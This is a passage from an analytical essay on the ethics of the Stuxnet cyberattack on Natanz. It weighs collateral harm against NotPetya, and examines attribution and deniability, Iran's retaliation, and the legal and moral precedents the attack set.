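| Narrow spread, strict target check | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $20 | $30,000 |
| Wide spread, no target check, payload wipes computers | 100,000 | 1 | $7,000 | $20 | $702 million |

With the strict check, the expected harm from misfires, *p* × *h*, is $10 a machine, less than the $20 clean-up cost. Making the check even stricter would achieve little, and the attacker could prevent more harm by reducing the spread. With the loose check, misfires account for almost all of the expected harm. The expected harm from misfires equals the clean-up cost when *p* is *c*/*h*, which is 2 in a million in this example.

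The clean-up cost is hard to estimate. Rowe's total includes one second per machine, worth about three cents, because he assumes that antivirus software removed the worm along with other malware. But he says in the same paper that restoring a computer properly should cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000 a machine, cleaning up 100,000 machines would cost $300 million, about a hundred times his figure for all of Stuxnet's collateral damage. Most owners surely did nothing so thorough. But a factory that found the worm on a computer used to program its controllers had good reason to rebuild that computer. If one machine in a hundred needed a rebuild, the cost would be $3 million.

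Stuxnet's good record does not prove that *p* was low. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a probability as high as about 3/*n*. If the payload never fired on any of the 40,000 machines outside Iran, *p* could still have been as high as about 3 in 40,000. That would mean three expected misfires, which would cost $30 million at $10 million each. The reason to think the real risk was far smaller is the code's target check, which anyone can examine.

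The machines are not independent trials either. If Stuxnet's developers had made a mistake in the target check, the payload might have fired at every plant of a certain type in the same month. Expected harm hides this risk because it is an average. Two weapons can each have an expected harm of $3 million, even if one causes small losses everywhere and the other has a tiny chance of wrecking hundreds of factories. A cautious government should prefer the weapon that causes small losses.

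### Costs that the formula leaves out

Some harms do not grow with the number of infected machines. Stuxnet's makers used digital certificates belonging to two uninvolved companies, Realtek and JMicron, which both make computer components in Taiwan. Windows trusts certain software because its maker has signed it with such a certificate, and Stuxnet's drivers carried valid signatures from both companies. Symantec thinks someone may have entered the companies' premises to steal the certificates, since the two were close together. The authority that had issued the certificates revoked both in July 2010.

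Rowe compares tampering with software that everyone uses to poisoning a well. He also argues that this kind of impersonation resembles perfidy, the war crime of attacking while disguised as a civilian. That second comparison goes too far, because the ban on perfidy exists to keep soldiers from treating every civilian as a possible killer, and a forged driver does not make soldiers suspect civilians. The comparison with the well is better. Users install updates because they trust the signature, and those who stop trusting it will be slower to fix dangerous flaws.

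The attackers also had to keep quiet about flaws in Windows that they could have reported to Microsoft, which left all Windows users exposed. According to Symantec's timeline, another malicious program was already using the memory-stick flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine published the details of a flaw in Windows printing in April 2009. Microsoft fixed the first in August 2010 and the second that September. If the attackers knew of either flaw long before then, their silence helped any criminal who also knew. Criminals could also later copy Stuxnet's methods, and Rowe estimates the cost of that.

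The formula needs a separate term, *F*, for these costs, because the attacker incurs them even if *N* is small. A government that counts only infected machines will underestimate the harm of a well-confined attack.

### The people inside the plant

Workers at Natanz were closest to the danger. The gas in the centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride, reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is poisonous and burns the lungs. In 1986 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride burst at a plant in Oklahoma and killed a worker.

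A comparable release from Stuxnet was unlikely. A centrifuge runs close to a vacuum and holds very little gas. The Langner Group notes that at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibars, roughly a tenth of normal air pressure. So even the valve attack could not have raised the pressure inside the machines above that of the surrounding hall, and a crack would have drawn air in before it let much gas out. The staff were also used to broken rotors. A shattering rotor could still injure someone, and Iran has made an unconfirmed claim of a death in such an accident.

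The false readings were more dangerous, because they would have hidden faults that the attackers had not caused. During the valve attack, alarms that relied on the sensors would have stayed silent, and the plant's own program could no longer open the valves that relieve excess pressure. If an unrelated leak had started then, the operators might have learned of it from someone in the hall instead of from their instruments. The later attack was safer in this respect, because it left the cascade protection system working, so the plant could still isolate broken machines.

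Sanger reports that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The deception therefore put workers beside machines that the attackers were trying to break, where neither the worm's target check nor its end date could protect them.

The attackers also intended some of the harm to the staff. One participant told Sanger that the failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid, and another official said they had learned that Iran was firing people. Losing a job is a much smaller harm than being bombed, but the plan depended on innocent engineers taking the blame, so their dismissal was hardly a side effect. Because Iran was searching for saboteurs, the engineers could also have suffered worse than dismissal.

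If Langner is right that the valve attack stopped short of catastrophic damage in order to avoid discovery, that caution also protected the workers. But an attacker that no longer cared about secrecy would not have had that reason to hold back.

### NotPetya, where the damage spread too

On 27 June 2017 another worm, NotPetya, caused the disaster that critics of Stuxnet had feared. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. The worm copied itself across company networks and scrambled the data on the computers it reached. It demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore the data.

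NotPetya's targeting consisted almost entirely of its starting point. Once inside a network it damaged whatever it could reach, including the foreign offices of multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. The American journalist Andy Greenberg gave these figures in 2018:

| Victim | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, an American drug maker | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
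| Saint-Gobain, a French construction-materials company | $384 million |
| Maersk, a Danish shipping company | $300 million |
| All victims, by a White House estimate | More than $10 billion |

The total is more than 3,000 times Rowe's estimate for Stuxnet, although Microsoft detected NotPetya in only about 65 countries. Maersk had to reinstall some 45,000 personal computers, and its loss works out to about $6,700 per computer. US hospitals also lost the use of their computers, which put patients at risk.

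Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets, mainly through trusted connections between businesses. They differed in harm because *p* was close to 0 for Stuxnet and close to 1 for NotPetya. NotPetya's developers could have added a target check or a list of Ukrainian networks, but did not. Since a weapon made of code can be very precise or almost entirely indiscriminate, premise 3 cannot be true of code in general and has to be shown for each weapon.

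### How reliably code can recognize its target

The philosopher Ryan Jenkins has argued that Stuxnet should make people optimistic that cyberwar can be discriminate and proportionate. He grants that it infected many computers besides its targets, but notes it is unclear whether it damaged any of them. In 2010 some people blamed Stuxnet for a power failure on an Indian communications satellite, but India's space agency ruled that out.

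Rowe accepts that Stuxnet limited direct damage well, but calls the hope that cyberattacks in general can do so an illusion. Code can read technical details such as a computer's address and the software it runs, but these rarely reveal what the computer is for. A block of military addresses may include a hospital or a housing office. Armed forces use much the same software as everyone else, and a wary target can set up decoys or disguise itself as something harmless. Attackers can reduce the uncertainty by spying on the target for longer, but this makes them more likely to be caught.

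Jenkins is right about Natanz, but Rowe is right about many other targets. Hardly any facilities except enrichment plants run long rows of motors at a thousand hertz, so a technical description of the machinery was almost enough to identify the site. The Langner Group points out that power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers in each industry, so code written for one plant might well match another. Even at Natanz, the target check could recognize a cascade but could not detect whether the uranium was for a reactor or a bomb.

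Stuxnet also relied on unusually good intelligence, some of it apparently from an insider. A government that knows less about its target can keep the check strict and risk the payload never firing, or loosen the check and risk the payload firing in the wrong place. Pressure to show results favours loosening it.

Premise 3 holds for Stuxnet if the comparison is with an air raid and the measure is deaths. It does not hold in the stronger sense that the attackers controlled what they had released. To control the effects of sabotage by code, an attacker would need:

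1. A target check that tests how the machinery behaves as well as what is installed, and that the attacker has tried out on similar civilian equipment.
2. A way in that does not depend on self-copying or, failing that, a design in which each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average.
3. An end date that applies to the payload as well as to the spreading code, and that works even if the attacker loses contact with both.
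4. Intelligence recent enough to show that the target has not changed, and a payload that does nothing if it has.
5. Alarms and safety systems that keep working wherever a hidden fault could injure somebody. The valve attack on Natanz would have failed this requirement.
6. An estimate of *N*, *p*, *h*, *c* and *F*, including the worst plausible case, that the official who approves the attack sees beforehand.
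7. A plan to remove the code from bystanders' machines and, as Rowe proposes, to tell the victims afterwards exactly what the attacker changed. An attacker can hardly do that while denying the attack.

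## Secrecy, attribution and the risk of retaliation

Premise 4 is that code is less likely than bombs to start a war. It rests largely on deniability, which is an attacker's ability to avoid acknowledging an attack, whether or not others suspect the truth. If nobody claims an attack and nobody can prove who made it, the victim has a weaker case for retaliating and an excuse not to. William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile has a return address and a computer virus generally doesn't.

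### Suspicion, proof and acknowledgement

A government can know who attacked it without being able to prove it, and an attacker can stay silent even when everyone knows. Attribution can therefore mean knowledge, proof or admission, and Stuxnet was attributed more fully in some of these senses than in others.

| Kind of attribution | What it takes | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Evidence in the code or in network records | It suggested a state with large resources but did not identify one |
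| Confident and private | A government sure enough to act, perhaps on intelligence it cannot publish | Iran blamed "Westerners" by November 2010; how sure it was is unknown |
| Public proof | Evidence that outsiders can check | None; the case rests mainly on unnamed officials |
| Acknowledgement | A statement by the attacker | None |

To retaliate, a victim must also notice that it was attacked, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) treats this as part of the attribution problem. According to Singer (2015) in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, the Iranian engineers first put the failures down to chance. They later suspected faulty parts or tampered hardware, but every machine they checked seemed fine. Iran apparently did not know about the worm until the middle of 2010, so it could not have retaliated for it before then.

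A victim that knows who attacked it may still not know how much blame the attacker deserves. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that culpability is hard to judge because cyber operations have several stages and purposes and take effect indirectly, yet retaliation has to be timely, clear and proportionate. Iran would face this difficulty with the Netherlands. Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited the man who got into Natanz, but it is unclear how much the Dutch government knew about what the worm would do.

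How sure a victim needs to be depends on the response it has in mind. Let *q* be its confidence that it has the right suspect, *B* the value of punishing the guilty party and *L* the cost of punishing an innocent one. Retaliation is worthwhile when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *L*, or *q* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If a missile strike on the wrong country would do nine times as much harm as a strike on the right one would do good, the victim should be more than 90 per cent sure who attacked it before launching one. Retaliating with a deniable cyberattack would do less harm if the victim were mistaken. If that harm were only as great as the benefit of hitting the right country, the victim would need to be just over 50 per cent sure. Deniability therefore protects an attacker better against missiles than against a retaliatory cyberattack.

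Rowe writes that a country may suspect who attacked it, but the rest of the world needs "legal-quality evidence" before it can endorse a response, so a counterattack is very hard to justify after an attack made purely with code. A victim that followed this rule would rarely hit an innocent country, but attackers could count on it not to retaliate without such evidence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* finds that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence.

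### The case for leaving an attack unclaimed

Martin Libicki, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, gave the fullest argument for secrecy in a 2011 essay that Siboni reprints. When a state neither admits nor denies what it has done, he argues, other states can pretend it didn't happen, which can be useful even when there is no real doubt that it did. Hardly anyone doubts that Israel has nuclear weapons, but it has never announced them, so neighbouring governments can more easily resist public pressure to build their own.

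Libicki applies this to 2010, when North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. South Korea could have answered by disrupting a North Korean factory with code. To respond, North Korea would have had to admit that the factory had been hacked, and then show that South Korea did it and not the United States or Japan. Governments also dislike admitting they were hacked because it makes them look careless, whereas a country can take pride in standing up to bombs. Leaders who don't want a fight can also dismiss even good evidence as inconclusive.

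Iran's behavior largely fits this argument. When early reports named the Bushehr reactor as the target, Iran denied that the worm had affected it. At the end of November, President Ahmadinejad conceded some damage but said his experts had dealt with it. Libicki notes that calling the worm an act of war after months of silence and denials would have been quite a reversal.

If such a pretence prevents a war, people on both sides benefit, which is a serious moral argument for it. But governments can also stay silent about air strikes. Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007 and did not officially admit it until 2018, although Libicki says there was no doubt about who had done it. Syria cleared the site and did not retaliate. Silence is easier to keep after cyber sabotage, and no government could have stayed silent about a campaign the size of the one in June 2025, but silence about a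 single raid can also make it easier for the victim not to retaliate.

### What secrecy costs

Libicki ends his essay by warning that states that never expect to be called to account may claim the right to do all sorts of mischief. He considers this dangerous even if they are right that nobody will catch them. Rowe similarly treats responsibility for one's conduct as a basic principle of the ethics of war. Nobody has answered for the spread of Stuxnet. James Cartwright, a retired American general, is the only official known to have faced charges in connection with the operation. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with reporters, and Obama pardoned him.

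Secrecy also keeps citizens from judging a decision that could take them to war. American law requires the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees of covert action, so a few legislators probably knew about the operation. But they could not debate it in public or consult independent engineers. Obama got a hedged answer about damage outside the plant, and such engineers might have pressed for a better one.

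Immanuel Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't survive being made public. A defender of covert sabotage can reply that a government need only publish its rules, such as what kind of threat justifies sabotage and who must approve it, while keeping each operation secret. That is a good reply, but the United States did not publish its rules. Obama's directive on cyber operations, signed in October 2012, was secret until Edward Snowden leaked it the next year.

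When a state keeps an attack secret, bystanders lose any chance of redress. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a case Rowe cites as an error caused by outdated intelligence. The United States apologized and eventually paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. No government acknowledged Stuxnet, so the companies that had to remove it from their computers had nobody to ask for compensation. Acknowledgement would not have guaranteed them any money, since courts rarely let people sue a foreign state, but without it no government could pay them voluntarily.

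A victim may also blame the wrong party. Lewis (2020), in a journal for former American intelligence officers, quotes an early analysis that listed the United States, Israel, Britain, Russia, China and France as possible creators of the worm. Libicki reports that Iran suspected its Russian contractors of helping the worm into Natanz, knowingly or not, and that the suspicion soured its relations with them. He adds that someone could have planted the clues in the code that pointed to Israel.

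Mistakes of this kind could start a war. Libicki imagines a state that secretly disrupts the command systems of two neighbours to stop them fighting each other. Each would probably blame the other, and he concedes that one of them might take the disruption for the start of an invasion. Schulze (2020) reports a more general argument that cyberattacks can escalate a conflict because they create uncertainty and ambiguity. Rowe points out that spying and sabotage require the same access to a computer, so a government that finds an intruder in its air defences may not know which to expect. Ambiguity can frighten a government that already fears an attack, even though it helps to calm one that wants to avoid a fight.

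### Iran's retaliation

In 2011 Libicki found no noticeable retaliation by Iran. In August 2012 a virus wiped data from roughly 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Another attack hit the Qatari gas producer RasGas shortly afterwards. That September, attackers began a long series of traffic floods that blocked the websites of American banks.

Iran was probably responsible for the attacks on Aramco and the banks. Aanonsen treats Iran's use of a wiper in 2012 as established. In an April 2013 briefing, which The Intercept published two years later, the National Security Agency also attributed the Aramco attack to Iran. In 2016, American prosecutors indicted seven Iranians over the attacks on the banks, which had cost the victims tens of millions of dollars. The prosecutors said that the seven worked for companies employed by the Iranian government, but no trial has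 tested the evidence.

The motive is less certain. The National Interest's *Stuxnet and the Dangers of Cyberwar* found it unclear whether the attacks on the banks were a response to Stuxnet, the killings of Iranian scientists or something else, or just Iran's usual hostility. According to the NSA briefing, intercepted communications pointed to retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector, which could mean the worm, the killings or both. Sanctions were another likely motive, since in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the international bank messaging network cut off Iranian banks. Stuxnet was probably one of several reasons for the attacks on the banks. It explains the Aramco attack less well, because a wiper had hit Iran's own oil industry in April 2012.

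Defenders of Stuxnet can say that no war followed, and for about 15 years none did. The strikes of 2025 and the campaign of 2026, which *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) discusses, were attacks on Iran, not Iranian revenge for the worm. But the response to Stuxnet hit Saudi Arabia and the customers of American banks, though neither had any known part in the operation.

A fair estimate of Stuxnet's harm should include part of the cost of the Aramco attack. At $3,000 a machine, restoring 30,000 computers would cost $90 million, about 30 times Rowe's figure for all of Stuxnet's collateral damage. Even if there was only a one in ten chance that the attack would not have happened without Stuxnet, the expected cost was $9 million. The usual accounts of Stuxnet's precision leave this out, though it is tiny compared with the cost of a war.

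Iran seems to have responded to different attacks in different ways. In February 2012 someone attached a magnetic bomb to an Israeli diplomatic car in New Delhi, the method that assassins had used on scientists in Tehran, and Indian police suspected Iranian involvement. If Iran responds to killings with bombs and to cyberattacks with cyberattacks, that supports premise 4. However, it can also respond by enriching uranium to a higher level. Two days after the blackout at Natanz in 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent, which it had never done before, and President Hassan Rouhani called this a response to the saboteurs' malice. Whatever caused the blackout, a response like that defeats the purpose of counterproliferation, even though it involves no violence.

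### Lindsay's argument about deterrence

Lindsay concludes that cyber options are "most attractive when deterrence is intact". Deterrence means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. While deterrence holds, a state that wants to harm a rival has reason to choose something milder than open force. The rival, if weaker, has reason to tolerate a limited injury because a war would be worse. On this view, Stuxnet was possible because neither side wanted a war.

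In the exchange of letters *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), Lindsay takes the restraint in the worm's design as a sign that the planners worried about getting caught, as Langner does. Secrecy made the attack possible but also limited the damage it could do. Lindsay argues that states mostly use code for things well short of war because code by itself is of little use for coercing or conquering an enemy.

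The calm after Stuxnet may therefore owe more to the balance of power than to the weapon. Iran's general caution supports this. Eisenstadt (2026), in *Deterrence and Escalation Dynamics with Iran*, describes avoiding another major conventional war as an "all-consuming preoccupation" for Iran since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran often acts through armed groups abroad so that it can deny involvement. He notes that the June 2025 war contradicted predictions that an American attack would bring massive retaliation and hundreds or thousands of American casualties. Since Iran showed restraint after being bombed openly, it would probably have shown restraint after Stuxnet even if the attack had not been deniable.

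American power did not deter every kind of retaliation, though. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* quotes two writers who think the United States should itself be wary of starting large-scale cyber warfare, because it depends so heavily on its networks. If Iran was behind the attacks on the banks, it chose a method against which American air power was of little use.

There have been too few attacks on nuclear sites to separate the weapon's effect on retaliation from that of the balance of power.

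| Attack | Attacker's stance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Air raid on Osirak, 1981 | Israel announced it | Iraq protested |
| Air raid on al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel kept silent until 2018 | None known |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Nobody has acknowledged it | Probably part of the motive for cyberattacks in 2012 |
| Air campaign against Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States announced it | Missiles that killed about 30 people in Israel; a missile attack on an American base in Qatar that killed nobody |

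Using code instead of an air raid probably lowered the risk of war with Iran. The table gives little reason to think that code is safer than a single raid, because neither the two air raids nor the worm led to war. But Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria was weak. Iran had missiles and an ally, Hezbollah, on Israel's border, and would have found an open raid in 2009 much harder to ignore than a worm it could play down.

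The events of 2025 also fit Lindsay's argument. By then Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies, so Iran's threats of retaliation carried less weight, and Iran's enemies used aircraft. Governments seem to have chosen cyber sabotage when they still feared the response. Eisenstadt warned that Iran's leaders might abandon their restraint if they thought their survival was at stake. A war aimed partly at those leaders began the same month he published, and it killed American troops as well as Israelis.

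There is some experimental evidence that people see cyber operations as the milder choice. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* cites survey experiments in which participants chose from a wide range of responses to a military crisis. Those who chose cyber options did so more often than not to calm the crisis. These results show the intentions of the people choosing the weapon, but Premise 4 also depends on the victim seeing the attack as milder, and a government that finds its nuclear plant sabotaged may not.

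So premise 4 probably holds for Stuxnet, but only because Iran feared a war with the United States and could pretend that little had happened. The same code might be much more dangerous against a country that thought it could win a war, or one that took the sabotage for the start of an invasion.

### Signed and acknowledged attacks

Rowe proposes a compromise in which the attacker acts in secret if necessary but admits responsibility afterwards. Because the attacker knows best what it changed and how to repair it, Rowe thinks it should give the victim a list of affected sites and software once hostilities end, much as an army should record where it laid mines. He also suggests putting a cryptographic signature in the code so that nobody else can claim the attack. The attacker would compute the signature from the code with a secret key. When it later published the matching public key, anyone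 could check that the holder of the secret key had signed exactly that code.

A signature can expose a false claim, but it doesn't force an attacker to admit responsibility. Rowe's timing also doesn't suit covert sabotage, because hostilities that nobody admits to have no official end. It would work better for a government to deposit the key with a court or legislative committee that had to publish it after a fixed period, say ten years. The victim could still save face during the crisis, and the people who approved the attack would know they would one day have to defend it.

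Rowe also suggests that a state may want to claim an attack immediately to gain political leverage. Claiming it would make the state easier to hold to account, but would remove the victim's excuse for not retaliating, which Libicki sees as the main benefit of ambiguity.

Governments have shown little interest in any of this. Rowe says this is because cyberweapons are too closely connected with espionage, and spies try to avoid attribution. If the United States or Israel admitted to Stuxnet, it would also concede responsibility for what was probably an illegal use of force, and it might expose agents, suppliers and foreign partners.

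Some governments have acknowledged cyberattacks when doing so carried little risk. In 2018 the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency described a campaign against Islamic State, with which Britain was already openly at war. In 2020 Trump confirmed that he had approved an attack two years earlier on a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. As far as anyone knows, both operations disrupted communications and broke no machinery. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges, was more serious, and admitting to it in 2010 might have forced Iran to respond. But Israel and the United States have since bombed Natanz openly, so fear of provoking Iran no longer explains why they stay silent about the worm.

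## The precedent the attack set

Premise 5 is that using code sets no precedent whose harms outweigh the gains. Critics who call Stuxnet a dangerous precedent may mean one of four things. A legal precedent exists if governments come to accept that kind of attack as lawful. A moral precedent is the rule the attacker relied on, which it must therefore allow everyone else to rely on too. A practical precedent is an example that others imitate because it seemed to work. A technical precedent consists of code and methods that others can reuse.

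An attack can set one of these precedents without setting the others. For example, it can teach other attackers a new technique without persuading anyone that such attacks are legal. A government can hardly change the law with an attack it hides, but anyone can study the code once somebody finds it.

### What governments said about Stuxnet

The case that Stuxnet set a legal precedent rests mostly on governments' silence about it. Fidler (2011) took the muted reaction as a sign that governments did not regard Stuxnet as a use of force, noting that even Iran, China, Russia and India had not applied the rules on force to it. He expected new rules that would leave states freer to attack each other with code than with bombs. In *Cyber Operations and the Threshold for Cyber Warfare* (2026), Wilson and Donnelly read the muted response as tacit acceptance of cyber sabotage, especially against nuclear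 proliferation.

Governments were not entirely silent. In January 2011 Russia's ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said the worm could have caused a "new Chernobyl" at the Bushehr power plant. Associated Press (2011) reported that he urged NATO to help find out who had released it. Rogozin was hardly accepting the attack, but he objected to the danger rather than raising the law on force, so his complaint doesn't contradict Fidler's claim.

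Iran was still playing down the attack. GPS Daily's *Russia calls for NATO probe into Iran cyber strike* reports that Iran's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had just denied that Stuxnet affected the nuclear programme.

Iran complained in September 2012, when Ali Akbar Salehi, by then foreign minister, told a UN meeting that cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear facilities were a grave violation of the principles of the UN Charter. In the Arms Control Law post *Did Stuxnet breach the UN Charter’s ‘Principles’?* (2012), Roscini describes this as perhaps Iran's first official position on the legality of Stuxnet. Capital FM (2012) quotes Salehi asking the Security Council to act against the states responsible. According to Ynetnews, he also spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing countries, and said it regarded any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities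 as a grave violation of international law and wanted a new treaty to ban such attacks. That position covers Stuxnet only if sabotage by code counts as an attack and Natanz was a peaceful facility.

Even then Iran was inconsistent. Eleven days before Salehi spoke, Abbasi (2012), the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA that those plotting against its facilities had achieved nothing and that its experts could now ward off cyberattacks. Iran also used stronger legal language about bombing than about Stuxnet. In a letter that the United Nations (2012) circulated, it condemned an Israeli threat to bomb its nuclear sites as a flagrant violation of the Charter and cited the ban on aggression. It had not called Stuxnet aggression, even though the worm had already broken its centrifuges. This gives Fidler's reading some support. However, Roscini notes that members of Iran's UN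 mission invoked the Charter's ban on force against cyberattacks in early 2013.

Iran protested much more forcefully after the air strikes of June 2025 than it had after Stuxnet. Iran Daily's *‘Breach of UN charter’: Iran urges accountability over nuclear site attacks* reports that Iran's UN ambassador asked other countries to condemn the strikes and hold the attackers accountable. Iran may consider bombing worse than sabotage, or it may have been unable to play the strikes down.

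### Why silence is weak evidence of acceptance

Customary international law develops when states act in a certain way and believe that the law allows or requires it. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that other states' failure to object can be evidence that they share this belief, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

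Stuxnet hardly met either condition. As Roscini argued, there was no legal claim for other governments to reject. He added that they were unsure who was behind the attack and how much damage it had caused, and that they were preoccupied with the Arab uprisings of 2011. A government's silence is not evidence of its view if it would have kept quiet whether or not it approved.

Fidler also points to how readily states tolerate cyber espionage. But almost every government spies and wants to keep spying, while few have broken machinery in another country. *The Sound of Silence*, a paper on international law in peacetime, argues for judging governments' silence separately for cyberattacks, espionage and information operations. On that approach, states' tolerance of spying is little evidence that they accept sabotage.

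Even if governments agreed that Stuxnet was not a use of force, they may still have thought it unlawful. Arms Control Law points out that sabotage short of force can still be an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs.

### The UN norms and later national positions

Governments have said more about the rules in general than about Stuxnet. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Israel, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. One was that a state should not breach its obligations under international law by using cyber operations to intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. On 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity to parts of western Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all members to follow the group's report.

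The norm would have protected Natanz only weakly. It prohibits damaging critical infrastructure only when doing so violates international law, so a government that thinks its sabotage is lawful can also think it complies. Each country decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, but an attacker could object that the norm was not meant to protect a plant suspected of making bomb material. Still, governments would have had little reason to agree to such a norm if they had seen Stuxnet as permission to sabotage each other's industry.

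Later national positions count more clearly against Fidler's prediction. In September 2012 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, said that cyber activities that directly cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. Iran's armed forces said in 2020 that cyber operations causing grave and widespread material damage can be a use of force, and Israel's deputy attorney general said something similar about physical damage that December. France and the Netherlands go further and accept that an operation might count as force even if it causes no physical damage. By 2026 more than thirty countries had published positions, and the African Union and the European Union had each issued a common position.

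The two states that probably built Stuxnet have both endorsed a test for the use of force that it arguably meets. Most governments have officially applied the existing rules to cyber operations instead of raising the threshold for force. Many still carry out operations they would not defend in public, and the law could change if they began to defend them, but they have not done so for sabotage like the attack on Natanz.

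### The rule with the roles reversed

A government can set a bad moral precedent even if the law stays the same. Stated broadly, the rule behind Stuxnet is that a state may secretly sabotage a facility it judges dangerous.

If Iran had used a worm to break a thousand centrifuges at the American enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010, it could have argued that the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, had neglected its treaty duty to negotiate disarmament, and had repeatedly threatened Iran. The US government would not have accepted this argument. In 2011, while the operation against Iran was reportedly still under way, the White House published a cyberspace strategy. As Foltz describes it in a US military journal, the United States reserved the right to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat, including with military force.

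American anger would not prove that Iran had done wrong, because people can be angry about legitimate actions, as tax evaders are about audits. To show that, the United States would need to state a rule that permits the attack on Natanz, forbids the one on Eunice, and would still seem reasonable to it if it were in Iran's position. The broad rule fails because it lets the attacker decide what is dangerous. In 2022, for example, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons, and UN officials said they knew of no such programme. The broad rule would have permitted Russia to sabotage those laboratories, and if its officials believed the claim, it would have been acting in good faith.

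A defender of Stuxnet therefore needs a narrower rule. There are several candidates:

| A state may sabotage a facility only if… | Does this permit Stuxnet? | What could a rival do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| the owner is an undemocratic state that threatens peace | Yes, if Iran is such a state | Declare its own enemies undemocratic and dangerous |
| sabotage would prevent a larger conflict | Yes, if war was likely | Attack almost any military project |
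| the facility makes only weapons of mass destruction | Not on the public evidence | Sabotage an American warhead factory |
| the Security Council has ordered work there to stop | Yes | Little, since it could not choose the target alone |

The first rule comes from James Lewis's *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012), which states that the United States has never used covert force against a democracy or against a nation that posed no threat to international peace. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's role in overthrowing Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. Iranians in particular have little reason to trust the United States to apply this rule fairly. The second rule resembles the principle of preventive force in Al Lewis's framework for measures short of war, and it too leaves the attacker to judge the danger.

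The Security Council rule is the best of the four because anyone can read the Council's resolutions, so a rival applying the rule in good faith would usually reach the same answer. But the five permanent members can veto any order against themselves or their allies, so the rule would in effect apply only to other countries. It would also allow a state to use force when the Council had chosen only sanctions, as it had with Iran. A stricter version that required the Council to approve the sabotage would have ruled out Stuxnet.

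Wilson and Donnelly propose judging a cyberattack by the kind of target, whether or not the attack causes damage, and they list nuclear plants among the targets that should be off limits. Their rule is easy to apply when the roles of attacker and target are reversed, but it would condemn Stuxnet outright, even though they describe Natanz as military infrastructure. It would also protect a plant that really was making material for a bomb.

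Secrecy makes it hard for an attack to set a narrower precedent. American officials may have told themselves they were attacking Natanz only because Iran had defied the Security Council. Since they never said so publicly, other governments could see only that a powerful state had sabotaged a plant it disliked. An attacker that wants others to learn a narrow rule has to state it publicly and then visibly follow it.

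### Whether others could reuse the worm

Analysts disagree about whether Stuxnet made later attacks technically easier. James Lewis thinks attacks of this kind usually work only once, because software companies fix the flaws they expose, and he says Stuxnet would not work if released again. Aanonsen calls the fear of reuse misleading, because the payload fitted only Natanz and attackers could learn little from the code about breaking into computers that they could not have learned from earlier worms.

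The Langner Group argues that although Stuxnet's target was specific, its tactics were generic. In the industrial controllers, the worm relied mostly on legitimate product features, which manufacturers cannot remove as quickly as they can fix a bug. Stuxnet also showed that the easiest way into a guarded plant may be through its contractors. The Langner Group expects every serious attacker to copy these ideas, and concludes that an operation meant to stop nuclear proliferation started the proliferation of cyber weapons.

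The disagreement is partly about different layers of the attack. Lewis is right that a patch can make the spreading code useless, but only on computers where it is installed. Within weeks of the worm's discovery, criminals were using the flaw that let it spread by memory stick in other malicious programs, and Kaspersky Lab reported in 2017 that the flaw was still among those attackers exploited most. This is the clearest case of technical reuse, although at least one criminal program had used the flaw before Stuxnet did. The criminals mostly wanted money and had no interest in breaking machinery. At the controller layer, Langner has the better argument about what attackers could learn, but less evidence that they learned it from Stuxnet.

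Lewis also argues that such attacks were coming even without Stuxnet. By his account, perhaps forty states had or were acquiring military cyber capabilities in 2012, and perhaps five could already destroy machinery with code. He thinks an attacker may publicly cite Stuxnet as an excuse, but that it would not be the real reason for the attack. His argument is plausible for Russia and China, which had been working on cyberattacks for years. It is less convincing for Iran. Lewis himself says restraint may weaken as states with a different tolerance for risk acquire advanced capabilities.

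### Later attacks on industry

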